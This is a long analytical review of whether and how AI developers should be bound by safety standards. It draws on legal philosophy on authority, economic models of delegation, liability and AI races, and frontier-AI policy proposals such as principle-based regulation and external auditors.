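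There are two main replies to Gur. Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, questions Gur's rejection of pre-emption and points to the role of judicial interpretation in deciding what a directive excludes. Spaak (2020), in *Review of Noam Gur, Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, suggests that Raz and the weighing theorists try to say what makes a decision correct, while Gur's disposition is better understood as a method for reaching a correct decision. Spaak's suggestion seems right, and it makes the dispute less troublesome for AI standards. A developer could believe that the correct decision always depends on the balance of reasons, and still follow the standard by habit because it knows that it weighs those reasons badly.

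### Good reasons to demand obedience and good reasons to disobey

The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argue that a rule-maker can have good reason to demand obedience in every case, even when the subject has good reason to disobey. Better judgement doesn't remove this conflict, which Alexander calls "the gap" and Schauer calls the asymmetry of authority.

Suppose 100 models score above the 10-point limit, and 90 of them are dangerous and should be withheld, while the other 10 are harmless. If the law let developers release any model they were sure was harmless, they might release all 10 harmless models and 30 dangerous ones. The legislature would be right to prefer 10 needless delays to 30 dangerous releases, so it should demand compliance for all 100. Yet a developer with one of the harmless models would be right to want to release it.

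Raz could reply that 40 developers feel sure and only 10 of them are right, so a developer that knows these figures should distrust its own certainty. This is a good answer for most of the 40, but a weaker one for a developer with much stronger evidence than the rest, which may know that it is one of the 10. The legislature could let such developers apply for a waiver, with the evidence judged by reviewers who don't sell models. The legislature would still need to penalize developers that don't wait for a decision.

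### Who is entitled to decide how much risk to accept?

David Estlund calls the step from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the *expert/boss fallacy*. Even if an expert is right about what everyone should do, people can still ask what makes the expert the boss. The objection applies equally to a developer that claims final authority because it knows its model best and to a committee that claims it because its members know more than the developer.

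Democratic theorists look for the missing right in how people make a decision. In an earlier critique of Raz, Hershovitz argued that a government's legitimacy depends partly on its procedures, particularly on whether the people it governs have a say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the underlying argument. People who share a society need some common rules but disagree about what they should be, so not everyone can have their way. A vote in which everybody counts equally is a fair way to settle the matter. Someone who then ignores the result claims a right to decide that overrides everyone else's equal right. Jeremy Waldron bases this argument on respect for other people's opinions, and Thomas Christiano on equal concern for their interests.

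On this account, a democratic decision can still pre-empt a person's own judgement, but for a different reason from Raz's. Dissenters set their own views aside to treat others as equals, rather than because doing so makes them more likely to be right. But most of these theorists deny that a majority has authority to abolish the basic equality that justifies its rule.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how much risk people should tolerate. If the legislature sets the limit at 10 points and a developer releases a 12-point model because it considers 15 tolerable, the developer has made its own opinion count for more than anyone else's, even if 15 is the better limit. Most people who would suffer from a break-in can't negotiate with the developer, and voting may be their only way to influence how much risk they bear.

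The argument is much weaker on factual questions. A vote can settle how many extra break-ins a society will accept, but not how many a model will cause. Estlund himself doesn't think fairness is enough, because tossing a coin is also fair. He requires a democratic procedure to do better than chance at reaching good decisions.

Critics of Christiano ask why fairness that everyone can see should take priority over a good outcome. He answers that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society is reasonably just, given how often they disagree and make mistakes. His answer is more convincing when nobody can show which outcome is best, as with a choice between tolerating 8 points and 10, than when one choice would clearly cause more deaths.

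The democratic argument also depends on who gets to vote. An attacker can use a model released in California to break into the computers of a hospital in Lisbon, whose patients have no vote in California. If exposure to a risk entitles people to a say, no national legislature represents everyone it should. A national standard still gives more of the people at risk a say than a developer's board does, but the democratic argument for it is incomplete.

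### The value of control

In a draft paper, *Authority and Control*, Viehoff (2025) starts from the usefulness of authority, which he treats as the power to control what other people do just by telling them. A head chef can have the fish poached instead of fried by saying so, and can therefore plan a whole menu around other people's work. On his account, authority is normally justified when such control is valuable and the subject has sufficient reason to help bring that value about. The control may be valuable to the person in charge, the subject or somebody else. Pedestrians, for instance, benefit from a government's control over how fast people drive through a residential area.

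A regulator might want such control because attackers' methods change. If someone discovers a new kind of attack, the regulator could tell every developer to add it to the trial within days, without having to persuade or pay each one or catch those that refused.

This also lets Viehoff answer the problem of mistaken directives. Critics of Raz say that even if a person does better by generally following an authority, that is no reason to follow it when it is wrong. Viehoff answers that if people follow only the instructions they consider correct, and can't reliably tell which those are, the authority has less control on every occasion. A developer that withholds a 12-point model may therefore be preserving something of value, even though the model is harmless.

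Viehoff agrees with Darwall that the financial expert lacks authority. He explains that nobody has to maximise the return on their savings, and the client may prefer to own shares in a favourite football club. The comparison doesn't hold for AI developers, because they aren't free in the same way to decide not to care about other people's networks.

Viehoff's theory seems right that control can be valuable, but its value depends on who has it. An incompetent regulator that could quickly redirect every developer might do more damage than one that nobody obeyed. So Viehoff's approach still needs Raz's comparison of who would decide better, although it adds other considerations.

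### Legislatures, agencies and private standards bodies

Democratic theories give most authority to a legislature, at least over how much risk is tolerable. Raz's theory gives it less, because few legislators could design a trial or would notice when one had gone out of date. A statutory limit is also hard to change quickly, so it provides little of the control that Viehoff values.

An expert agency does better on both counts if it has skilled staff and some independence from the industry. Its democratic authority comes from the elected legislature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version of the democratic theory in which the elected assembly has authority in its own right and the executive has authority only as an instrument for carrying out the assembly's decisions. An agency that works out how to measure a risk limit set by the legislature fits this description well.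 If the legislature tells it only to require "reasonable" safety, the agency has to decide for itself how much risk the public should bear, and its claim to obedience is much weaker.

A private standards body may know the most because developers' engineers sit on its committees, but their presence is also a reason to doubt that its judgement is less biased than the developers'. The body is unelected, and its decisions typically rest on consensus only among those who take part. A hospital network, for example, is unlikely to send anyone to two years of meetings. Some European committee members told Pouget and Zuhdi that they lacked the authority to decide how much risk to fundamental rights was acceptable, and their concern was reasonable.

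Developers could agree to follow a private body's standards, and consent is one of the oldest accounts of how one party gains authority over another. Their consent might bind them to those standards, but it couldn't make the remaining risk acceptable to the people exposed to it, because developers can't consent on their behalf.

A private body can also acquire some authority without anyone appointing it. Viehoff gives the example of an emergency in which one bystander takes charge, sending one person for water and another for medication. The others ought to do as the leader says because it is now the easiest way for them to work together. Similarly, if every developer expects the others to report trial results in a particular format, each has good reason to use it, whoever designed it. This argument supports following a shared report format, and perhaps a shared minimum trial size, but it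 does not settle how many break-ins are tolerable.

Christiano describes a case that shows why a standards body might need to meet conditions beyond Raz's. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so bad at the job that the factory will produce fewer weapons under him than under anyone else. George acts better on his own reasons by following the Nazis' directives, so Raz's thesis seems to give them authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. A private committee could partly meet these conditions by publishing its reasoning and its members' financial interests, and giving outsiders a way to challenge its decisions.

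A public body would therefore have to decide how much risk is tolerable before a private standard could replace developers' judgement. The private committee could turn that decision into tests, and the public body could reject tests that didn't match it. Without such a decision, a law that treats passing the tests as sufficient lets the committee decide how much risk other people must accept.

### When the risk falls on other people

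Justifying a safety standard by its service to the developer seems strange when its benefits go mostly to others. A developer that withholds a 12-point model loses the revenue, while a hospital that avoids a break-in as a result does not know it benefited.

In Raz's sense, a standard serves a developer by helping it act on reasons it already has, including its duty not to expose hospitals to serious danger. The theory would fail if serving the developer meant advancing its interests.

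Safety is therefore a better case for Raz than saving for retirement. Darwall himself says that the normal justification thesis is plausible only where the relevant reasons involve obligations of some kind. Coyne tests this by making the man in bed a lawyer who has to get up to file documents for a client's asylum claim. Staying in bed would now fail his client as well as being foolish. Darwall agrees, but denies that the person hired to wake the lawyer has any special authority, since anyone could legitimately demand that he get up. Coyne thinks the lawyer may have a moral duty to follow the hired person's orders, if that is the only way he will get up. But Coyne traces this duty to morality rather than to a general principle about acting on one's reasons.

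By the same reasoning, a developer that can't be trusted to judge its own models may have a moral duty to follow a standard. It owes this duty to the people at risk, and the committee is only a means of meeting it. If the developer releases a 12-point model, the hospital has a complaint against the developer, whether or not the committee does. The developer's objection that it never agreed to be regulated is also weaker because outsiders never agreed to the risk.

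However, the developer's duties may not be precise enough to settle the standard. They surely rule out releasing a model that the developer knows will shut down hospitals, but they may not settle whether the chance of a serious break-in can be as high as 1 in 1,000 or must be no more than 1 in 10,000. Raz allowed authorities to draw lines where reasons don't determine an answer, but his theory gives little guidance on who should draw them when people disagree about how much risk strangers should bear. The democratic theories are stronger on this question. It seems reasonable to combine the two, using Raz's comparison to decide who should measure the risk and a democratic procedure to decide how much of it to allow.

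### Coercing a developer that has no duty to defer

None of these theories may succeed in giving every developer a duty to defer. Binding standards could still be justified, just as an inspector could be right to fine Raz's expert pharmacologist. A discussion on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, uses "legitimacy" for the permission to coerce and "authority" for the power to create a duty to submit, and points out that a government could have one without the other. (Most of the writers above use "legitimate authority" for something closer to the second.)

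A very skilled driver might be safe at 50 miles an hour on an empty road where the limit is 30, and perhaps she has no duty to defer to the limit there. The police may still fine her, because they can't assess each driver's skill at the roadside, and a limit that exempted everyone who felt skilled would do little to protect anyone. For similar reasons, a state could fine an expert developer that breached a safety standard, even if the developer was right about its model's risks.

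There may also be a duty to obey the law that does not require deference. *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority* (Fives, 2023) describes pluralists who accept such a duty but reject authority and the deference that goes with it. Viehoff notes that the law usually regulates what people do and not their reasons for doing it. Staff in a large organisation may never think about a legal requirement, because they run their plans past a lawyer who would stop anything unlawful. A developer could comply with the 10-point limit this way while its executives still thought the limit was too strict.

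The state would still have to justify the coercion by showing that the rule prevents enough harm to make up for wrongly delaying some models, and that the penalties are proportionate. This is easier for a rule that protects outsiders than for one that protects developers from their own mistakes, because people with very different political philosophies tend to accept that a state may stop one person from seriously endangering another.

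Coercion is also more work than authority. As Viehoff points out, someone who controls others by threats has to monitor them and be ready to punish them, whereas people who accept an authority will follow its directions without supervision. A regulator that relies on fines alone would need inspectors who could tell whether a developer had run the trial as prescribed. Otherwise a developer that disagreed with the limit could recruit weaker attackers, report a gain of 6 points and release the model anyway.

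## Formal models of when a fixed standard beats an informed but biased developer

A regulator that sets one level of safeguards for all developers ignores what each knows about its own AI model. Letting developers choose can make use of that knowledge, but their choices will also reflect their wish to spend less. Economists call this the delegation problem, in which a principal (here the regulator) decides how much freedom to give an agent (the developer) that knows more but wants something slightly different.

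Bengt Holmström studied the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano solved important cases in 1991, and Wouter Dessein applied it to firms in 2002. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) covers the case in which the principal can't promise payments that depend on what the agent does. The principal can only choose a set of permitted decisions, such as a binding standard, and let the agent pick the one it prefers.

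### Discretion, a fixed level and a floor

Suppose safeguards run on a scale from 0, the lightest that anyone would seriously propose, to 1, the heaviest. Each AI model has a right level, θ, beyond which the drawbacks of further safeguards would outweigh the harm they prevented. Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developer sees θ but chooses θ − b, where b is its bias towards too few safeguards. This choice can fall below 0, because 0 represents light safeguards rather than none. The regulator knows the distribution of θ but not its value for any particular AI model. Society's loss is the square of the gap between the right level and the actual one, so a gap of 0.4 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.2.

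If the developer decides, the gap is always b and the loss is b².

If the regulator imposes one level on everybody, the developer's bias has no effect, but its knowledge goes unused. The best single level is 1/2, the middle of the range. The average squared gap between 1/2 and a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A floor at level f preserves some of that knowledge. A developer whose AI model has a right level above f + b would choose a level above the floor anyway, so it still falls short by b. Every other developer moves to f. The average loss is f³/3 + b³/3 + (1 − f − b)b². Raising the floor slightly reduces the loss for AI models at the floor that have too few safeguards and increases it for those that have too many. These effects balance when f = b, which minimises the average loss at b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.2, the best floor is 0.2, the middle of the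 range of right levels, 0 to 0.4, where the floor binds.

| Rule | Loss when b = 0.2 | Loss when b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| One fixed level of 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The best floor (0.2 or 0.4) | 0.029 | 0.075 |

A fixed level beats the developer's discretion once b exceeds about 0.29, because b² then exceeds 1/12. The best floor beats both until b reaches 1/2. At that point no developer would choose to exceed the floor, so it is equivalent to a fixed level.

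This puts numbers on Raz's comparison between following a directive and deciding for oneself. A single fixed level beats discretion when the developer's bias is more than about 29% of the range over which the regulator is uncertain. If the regulator could at least sort AI models into a less dangerous half and a more dangerous half, a separate fixed level for each would reduce the loss to 0.021, which beats discretion even at a bias of 0.2. Dessein similarly concluded that managers do better to delegate to an informed subordinate unless the subordinate's bias is large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

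Floors also improve with sorting. Separate floors of 0.2 and 0.7 for the two halves give a loss of 0.019.

The preference for floors doesn't depend on θ being evenly spread. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) show that when the bias is small, the best rule is a threshold for any smooth distribution of θ. Their agent may choose anything below the threshold, but a developer that wants too few safeguards is biased in the opposite direction, so the threshold becomes a floor.

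Their paper also examines principals who can't fully commit to a rule, a realistic worry about regulators. A developer with a bias of 0.2 that chooses 0.5 reveals that the right level is 0.7. The regulator would then want to require 0.7, and a developer that expects this will choose a level that reveals less. To benefit from the developer's knowledge, the regulator has to leave choices above the floor alone. This is awkward if the regulator also needs to revise the standard often, because developers' choices are some of its best evidence.

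### Two ways a floor can do harm

The first danger is setting the floor too high. At a bias of 0.2, a floor of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.083, twice the loss with no rule. Most of this, about 0.072, comes from excessive safeguards on AI models whose right level is below 0.6. The regulator still has some room for error, because any floor below 0.4 (twice the bias) is better than none.

A correct floor can do more damage than this if developers treat it as a target. Suppose the floor is 0.2 and every developer provides exactly that level of safeguards, perhaps because courts and customers accept a pass as sufficient. The loss is then about 0.173, more than four times the loss with no rule. For example, a developer whose AI model needs safeguards of 1 provides 0.2 instead of the 0.8 it would have chosen without the rule.

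The same standard can reduce the loss by a quarter or quadruple it, depending on what developers do after they meet it. A regulator that expects developers to do no more than the standard requires should set it near 0.5 and accept that it is choosing a fixed level.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the developer knows θ perfectly. If it instead takes noisy test results at face value, with a typical error of 0.25, its loss at a bias of 0.2 rises from 0.040 to about 0.103, and the fixed level does better. Even an unbiased developer would do worse than the fixed level if its typical error were more than 0.29. The argument for discretion therefore holds only if developers know a lot about their AI models, not just more than anyone else does.

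The regulator also needs to know the developer's bias to choose the best floor, but a rough guess is enough to choose a useful one. With an unbiased developer, a floor of 0.2 causes a loss of only 0.003, while a fixed level of 0.5 would cause a loss of 0.083. If the developer's bias is 0.4, the same floor cuts the loss from 0.160 to 0.088. The regulator has to estimate the actual size of developers' bias from their record.

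Enforcement is never complete. If developers ignore the floor half the time, the loss at a bias of 0.2 is about 0.035, midway between the losses under the floor and under discretion. Partial enforcement therefore loses much of the floor's benefit but is no worse than having no rule, at least if developers who ignore the floor behave as they would have without it.

The least realistic assumption is that too much caution is as bad as too little, even where too little could lead to a catastrophe. If having too few safeguards is instead nine times as bad as having too many by the same amount, and the developer's bias stays at 0.2, the loss from discretion rises to 0.360. The best fixed level rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with a loss of 0.188. The best floor rises to 0.6, which was a serious mistake when both errors were equally bad, and its loss is 0.168.

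The bias above which a fixed level beats discretion also halves, from 0.29 to 0.14. If under-caution were 100 times as bad, this threshold would be about 0.05, so even a slightly biased developer would do worse than a crude fixed level. A floor does at least as well as a fixed level in all these cases, provided developers are willing to exceed it.

The analysis above assumes that the developer's bias is fixed. A developer that expected to pay for the damage from a catastrophe would have a reason to choose more safeguards, so liability may be an alternative to a fixed standard.

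### Liability instead of a standard

Under liability, a company decides for itself how careful to be and pays for the harm it causes. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four things that determine whether liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

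His formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that each company knows how much harm it might do, while the regulator knows only the distribution across companies and has to set one standard. A liable company weighs the cost of care against the damages it expects to pay. If an accident would do £500 billion of harm, the developer has £50 billion and victims have a 60% chance of suing, the developer acts as though the harm were £30 billion, ignoring 94% of it.

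In Shavell's example, companies might cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best one requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The results under liability depend on how much of the harm companies expect to pay for.

| Company's assets and chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
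| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, combining a standard with liability works better than using either alone. The standard can be lower because the threat of a lawsuit pushes most of the more dangerous companies above it. In the bottom row, the threat is too weak to push any company beyond the standard, so liability adds nothing.

This is a strong argument against letting developers use compliance with the standard as a defence against lawsuits. If they could, no suit against a compliant developer would succeed. A standard that was a sensible minimum alongside liability would then be too low, because liability would no longer give developers a reason to take more care than the standard requires.

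A developer knows more than a government about its AI model, which favours liability, but the government may know more about attackers, partly from secret intelligence. Shavell extends his analysis to a regulator with knowledge that companies lack. Companies in the $80,000 row expect the part of the harm that only the regulator knows to be $10,000. If it is actually $20,000, the best standard to use alongside liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, it is best to have no standard, because companies are already more careful than they need to be. A regulator with good information about attackers could therefore justify a higher standard even if it knew little about AI models.

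**Ability to pay.** Large developers could pay for many ordinary harms, such as a break-in at one company, but not for the worst ones. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power, where the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, even if the harm is greater.

In Shavell's analysis, a company's care stops rising once the possible harm exceeds its assets. The shortfall in care therefore grows with the danger, which is worse than the constant bias in the delegation example. A single low minimum standard would do little to reduce this shortfall, because it would bind mostly on the least dangerous AI models. The most dangerous models need a higher minimum, if the regulator can identify them.

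Shavell points out that victims often don't sue when harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or is spread thinly over many people. A hospital may never learn that the hackers who broke into its network used an AI model, let alone which one. Kierans and colleagues add that developers disclose so little about their testing that liability is hard to establish even after harm occurs. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

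Shavell counts lower administrative costs as an advantage of liability, because courts have to act only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors also have to check developers who would never have caused an accident. This advantage is small for frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers and the possible harm is very large compared with an inspector's salary.

On this evidence, liability combined with a modest minimum standard seems reasonable for harms that a developer could pay for and a victim could trace. Liability is a poor way to control catastrophes, because the developer's superior knowledge doesn't help much if the developer can ignore most of the damage.

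### Deciding in advance or afterwards

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes precise rules from open-ended duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, by when officials decide what the law requires. They decide what a rule requires before people act, but courts usually work out what an open-ended duty required only after an accident. Kaplow calls these duties "standards", so the technical standards discussed here are mostly what he calls rules.

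A good rule costs more to write than an open-ended duty, because somebody has to investigate the problem first. It costs less to apply, because companies don't need expensive advice on what a court might say and the court doesn't have to work out from scratch what the law requires. The choice therefore depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a precise testing rule costs £10 million to write and £100,000 each time someone applies it, while an open-ended duty costs £1 million to write and £2 million per application. The rule is cheaper in total from the fifth application onwards.

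With frontier AI, the count has to include only the releases that come before the rule goes out of date. If new methods of attack made the rule useless after three releases, the research behind it would mostly have been wasted. That is another reason to reserve rules for requirements that recur with every release. A danger that has appeared in only one AI model so far is better left to a general duty of care.

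An open-ended duty can also require more than the industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't carry one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer under such a duty couldn't excuse itself by showing that its rivals tested just as little.

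Until a court rules on what a duty requires, the developer interprets it with the same bias that affects its judgement of risk. The prospect of a later judgment reduces that bias only if the developer expects to still exist when damages are due. For catastrophic harm, the savings Kaplow identifies from waiting to specify the duty are worth little, because a court would first apply it after the catastrophe.

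### Getting developers to reveal what they know

A better-designed law might combine the developer's knowledge with the regulator's impartiality. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats AI regulation as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with private information. Here, the companies that provide AI models know things the regulator doesn't. The regulator's rules succeed if each company's best strategy leads to the outcome the regulator would have chosen had it known what the company knows.

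A regulator can sort developers by their private estimates of risk, without measuring the risk itself, by letting them choose between safeguards and a deposit. As an invented example, suppose a developer can either install strict safeguards costing £20 million or deposit £500 million, which it loses if its AI model does serious harm. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 1% expects to lose £5 million by depositing the money, so it does that. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to lose £50 million, so it installs the safeguards.

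This does better than any floor, but it relies on payments, which the delegation example rules out. It also requires the developer to estimate the risk without deceiving itself, and someone to trace the harm afterwards. An overconfident developer would choose the deposit for a dangerous AI model that it believed was safe.

Several companies often contribute to one product, which is another complication. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both companies can invest in safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

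In their simplest case, with the revenue split equally, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. If the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. Final safety falls slightly, to 0.49. The developer's profit rises by nearly a third, while the specialist's almost vanishes. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, and the lowest reduces safety by about a quarter.

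Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire. But floors on both companies can help everyone. In the same case, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist doubles final safety and raises both profits by a third. Both gain because each wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so.

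Their result is a good reason against regulating only the companies that use frontier AI models. It is less useful for deciding how high the minimum standard should be, because they treat safety as something customers pay for. A hospital may pay for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but it has less reason to pay for one that won't help hackers break into someone else's network. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also studies AI supply chains, and combines liability-like safety costs with regulation in advance.

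### When developers race

The delegation example has a single developer and does not explain where the developer's bias comes from. Competition between developers can have the same effect as that bias, so the need for coordination is a strong reason to bind even expert developers.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety.

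Suppose capability and safety affect speed about equally, nobody knows how capable any team is, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the teams in the two-team case minded a rival's victory only half as much, both would choose complete safety.

If the law forced both teams to choose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its chance of winning without a disaster would double from 25% to 50%.

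In this race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the two teams know their own capabilities or each other's. A law that made developers publish their capability results without also limiting the risks they take might encourage some to cut corners. This is a decent argument for adopting the safety floor and the disclosure rule together, but a weak one for secrecy, since outsiders also need those results to check a developer's claims.

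Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when regulating a race does harm. In their short race, developers that skip precautions work faster but risk losing everything in a setback. If they work 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones:

- When the risk of a setback is above 78%, developers choose safety without a law.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off safe, but each gains by cutting corners. Only here does regulation help.
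- Below 33%, they are better off taking the risk, and a law that stops them reduces welfare.

The 33% threshold is the risk of a setback at which a group of developers would earn the same on average from working unsafely as from working safely. Unsafe developers earn the prize at 1.5 times the rate but keep it only if there is no setback. At a risk of 20%, they average 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, compared with 1 from working safely. At 50%, they average only 0.75.

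Applying these thresholds to frontier AI would be a mistake, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They find the same zones when the setback also hits rivals in the race, but they don't count harm to anyone else. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. The zone in which regulation does harm may therefore be very small for the dangers that make people want binding standards.

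Some of the same researchers later looked for a way to avoid over-regulating low-risk races without measuring the risk first. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model developers who choose whether to make a binding promise to work safely. Only those who break the promise are punished. In their simulations, most developers refuse to promise when the risk is low and work safely when it is high. Punishing only broken promises does better than punishing every unsafe developer, and in the middle zone it also produces more safety where punishment is inefficient.

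The middle zone works partly because developers willing to promise also skip precautions when they face a rival that refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. The threat may work between developers, but outsiders would bear much of the risk whenever a developer carried it out.

Frontier AI may also be less of a race than these papers assume. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing work concentrates on winner-takes-all contests, although shared testing or agreements to share extraordinary profits could favour cooperation. If several developers can prosper at once, each loses less by waiting, and a floor has less competitive pressure to counter. It would still have to address any bias that developers have apart from that pressure.

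## Policy arguments over rules, principles and licensed regulators for frontier AI

In the formal models, a regulator is able to write a standard, and the question is how strict it should be. Policy analysts disagree about whether anyone yet knows enough to write one for frontier AI, and about who should write it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter written for an Oxford handbook, treats the choice between precise rules and open-ended principles as a matter of degree. A principle might require only that frontier AI systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might set out a testing protocol. The 10-point limit on break-ins is a rule, but it would be a principle if it required only that the risk of break-ins be kept acceptable. The chapter argues that rules can go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

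Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

### Seven assumptions behind starting with principles

Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
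- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can assess a developer's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If risks change quickly and practices are immature, a detailed rule written now may require the wrong thing. If developers are the people most likely to find better methods, a rule that prescribes a method removes their reason to look for a better one. But developers with the wrong incentives would interpret a vague principle in their own favour, so somebody has to check their interpretation. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers submit safety cases before release and that regulators have investigative powers, and perhaps staff in developers' offices. The regulator would assess developers' methods and correct them where necessary,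 but would not have to design them.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive problem doesn't clearly favour principles. Developers that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also try to game a rule. Schuett and colleagues would introduce principles before rules, but the order can be reversed. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and later became more principle-based.

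They would also make some requirements specific from the start.

| Requirement | How specific it should be now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Handling reports of ordinary software flaws | Quite specific | Established schemes that reward people for reporting flaws can be copied |
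| Protecting models from theft | In between | Security agencies know a lot, but attacks peculiar to AI are less certain |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | General | The science is young, and the best method varies between models |
| Preventing misuse | General | The most effective techniques keep changing |

On this view, a law could already require developers to report how they ran the break-in trial and what the results were, but a 10-point limit would be premature.

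Under such a regime, the developer makes the first judgement about safety and the regulator can overrule it. The regulator therefore sets a minimum standard, but does so case by case. There is no passing score at which a developer can stop looking for dangers. The developer also has little to defer to, in Raz's sense, until the regulator tells it what to do.

### How the assumptions have held up

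Events since 2024 have strengthened the claim that frontier AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many proposed and enacted definitions of a frontier model would have missed the first reasoning models. Those models owe much of their ability to extra training after the initial stage, a technique that the definitions predated. OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in August 2026, which suggests that developers' own rules go out of date too.

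The claim that safety practices are immature is somewhat weaker than it was. METR found enough agreement among twelve developers' policies to list their common elements, and a law could require these without inventing new ones. However, the agreement may show only what the developers are all willing to do.

China has already written much more specific requirements. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a standard there that requires providers of generative AI to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Providers must also keep 500 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Governments can evidently write detailed rules quickly, but Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown.

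Developers' incentives still look like a problem. OpenAI's request for mandatory rules supports Schuett and colleagues' assumption, though a leading company might also welcome rules it already meets and its rivals don't.

Regulators' lack of expertise remains a serious constraint. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) reports salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new AI doctorates, which few agencies could match. American policy has also been unsteady. A 2023 presidential order required the federal standards agency, NIST, to develop guidance on testing AI, but President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025. A later government plan recommended new standards work but did not make compliance compulsory.

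The shortage of expertise supports Schuett and colleagues' argument against detailed rules, but it also weakens their alternative, which relies on skilled oversight. Without that oversight, a duty to be "safe and secure" leaves developers judging for themselves, much as they do now.

The assumption that assessing safety work is easier than specifying it seems only partly right. A regulator can easily see that 100 people per group is too few, but it may not be able to tell whether better prompting would have raised a model's score from 6 points to 12. Schuett and colleagues argue that governments can't specify how to draw out a model's full abilities because developers' staff know which techniques work on their own models. A regulator without that knowledge would also struggle to notice that a developer hadn't used the best technique.

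Ball questions whether legal uncertainty is tolerable, arguing that a single bad court ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. Such a delay matters even to a company that can afford any number of lawyers. But this concern applies less to a regulator that developers can consult before release than to a court that rules years afterwards.

### An auditor with the power to block a release

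Independent auditors could supply some of the expertise that regulators lack. Schuett and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 51 AI safety and governance experts, in which 98% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities and "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". This is weak evidence of support for binding standards because the sample was small, people who work on AI safety are probably keener on it than most, and the statements were about what laboratories should do, not what the law should require. Ball calls frontier AI governance a key demand of voters, but that is a political judgement, not a poll result.

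When an external red team only reports its findings, the developer still decides whether to release the model. Suppose a release also needed the red team's approval, and that the developer and the red team would each mistakenly clear 20 of 100 dangerous models. If their mistakes were independent, only about 4 of the 100 would be released.

That benefit can shrink in two ways. If the developer becomes less careful because someone else is checking, and clears 50 of the dangerous models, 10 get through. If the auditor only rereads the developer's own test results, it may make the same mistakes, and nearly all of the original 20 get through. So the auditor needs its own access to the model, and the developer must still have a duty to look for dangers.

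A second check also delays more harmless models. If the developer and the auditor each wrongly stop one harmless model in ten, independently of each other, together they would stop 19 out of 100.

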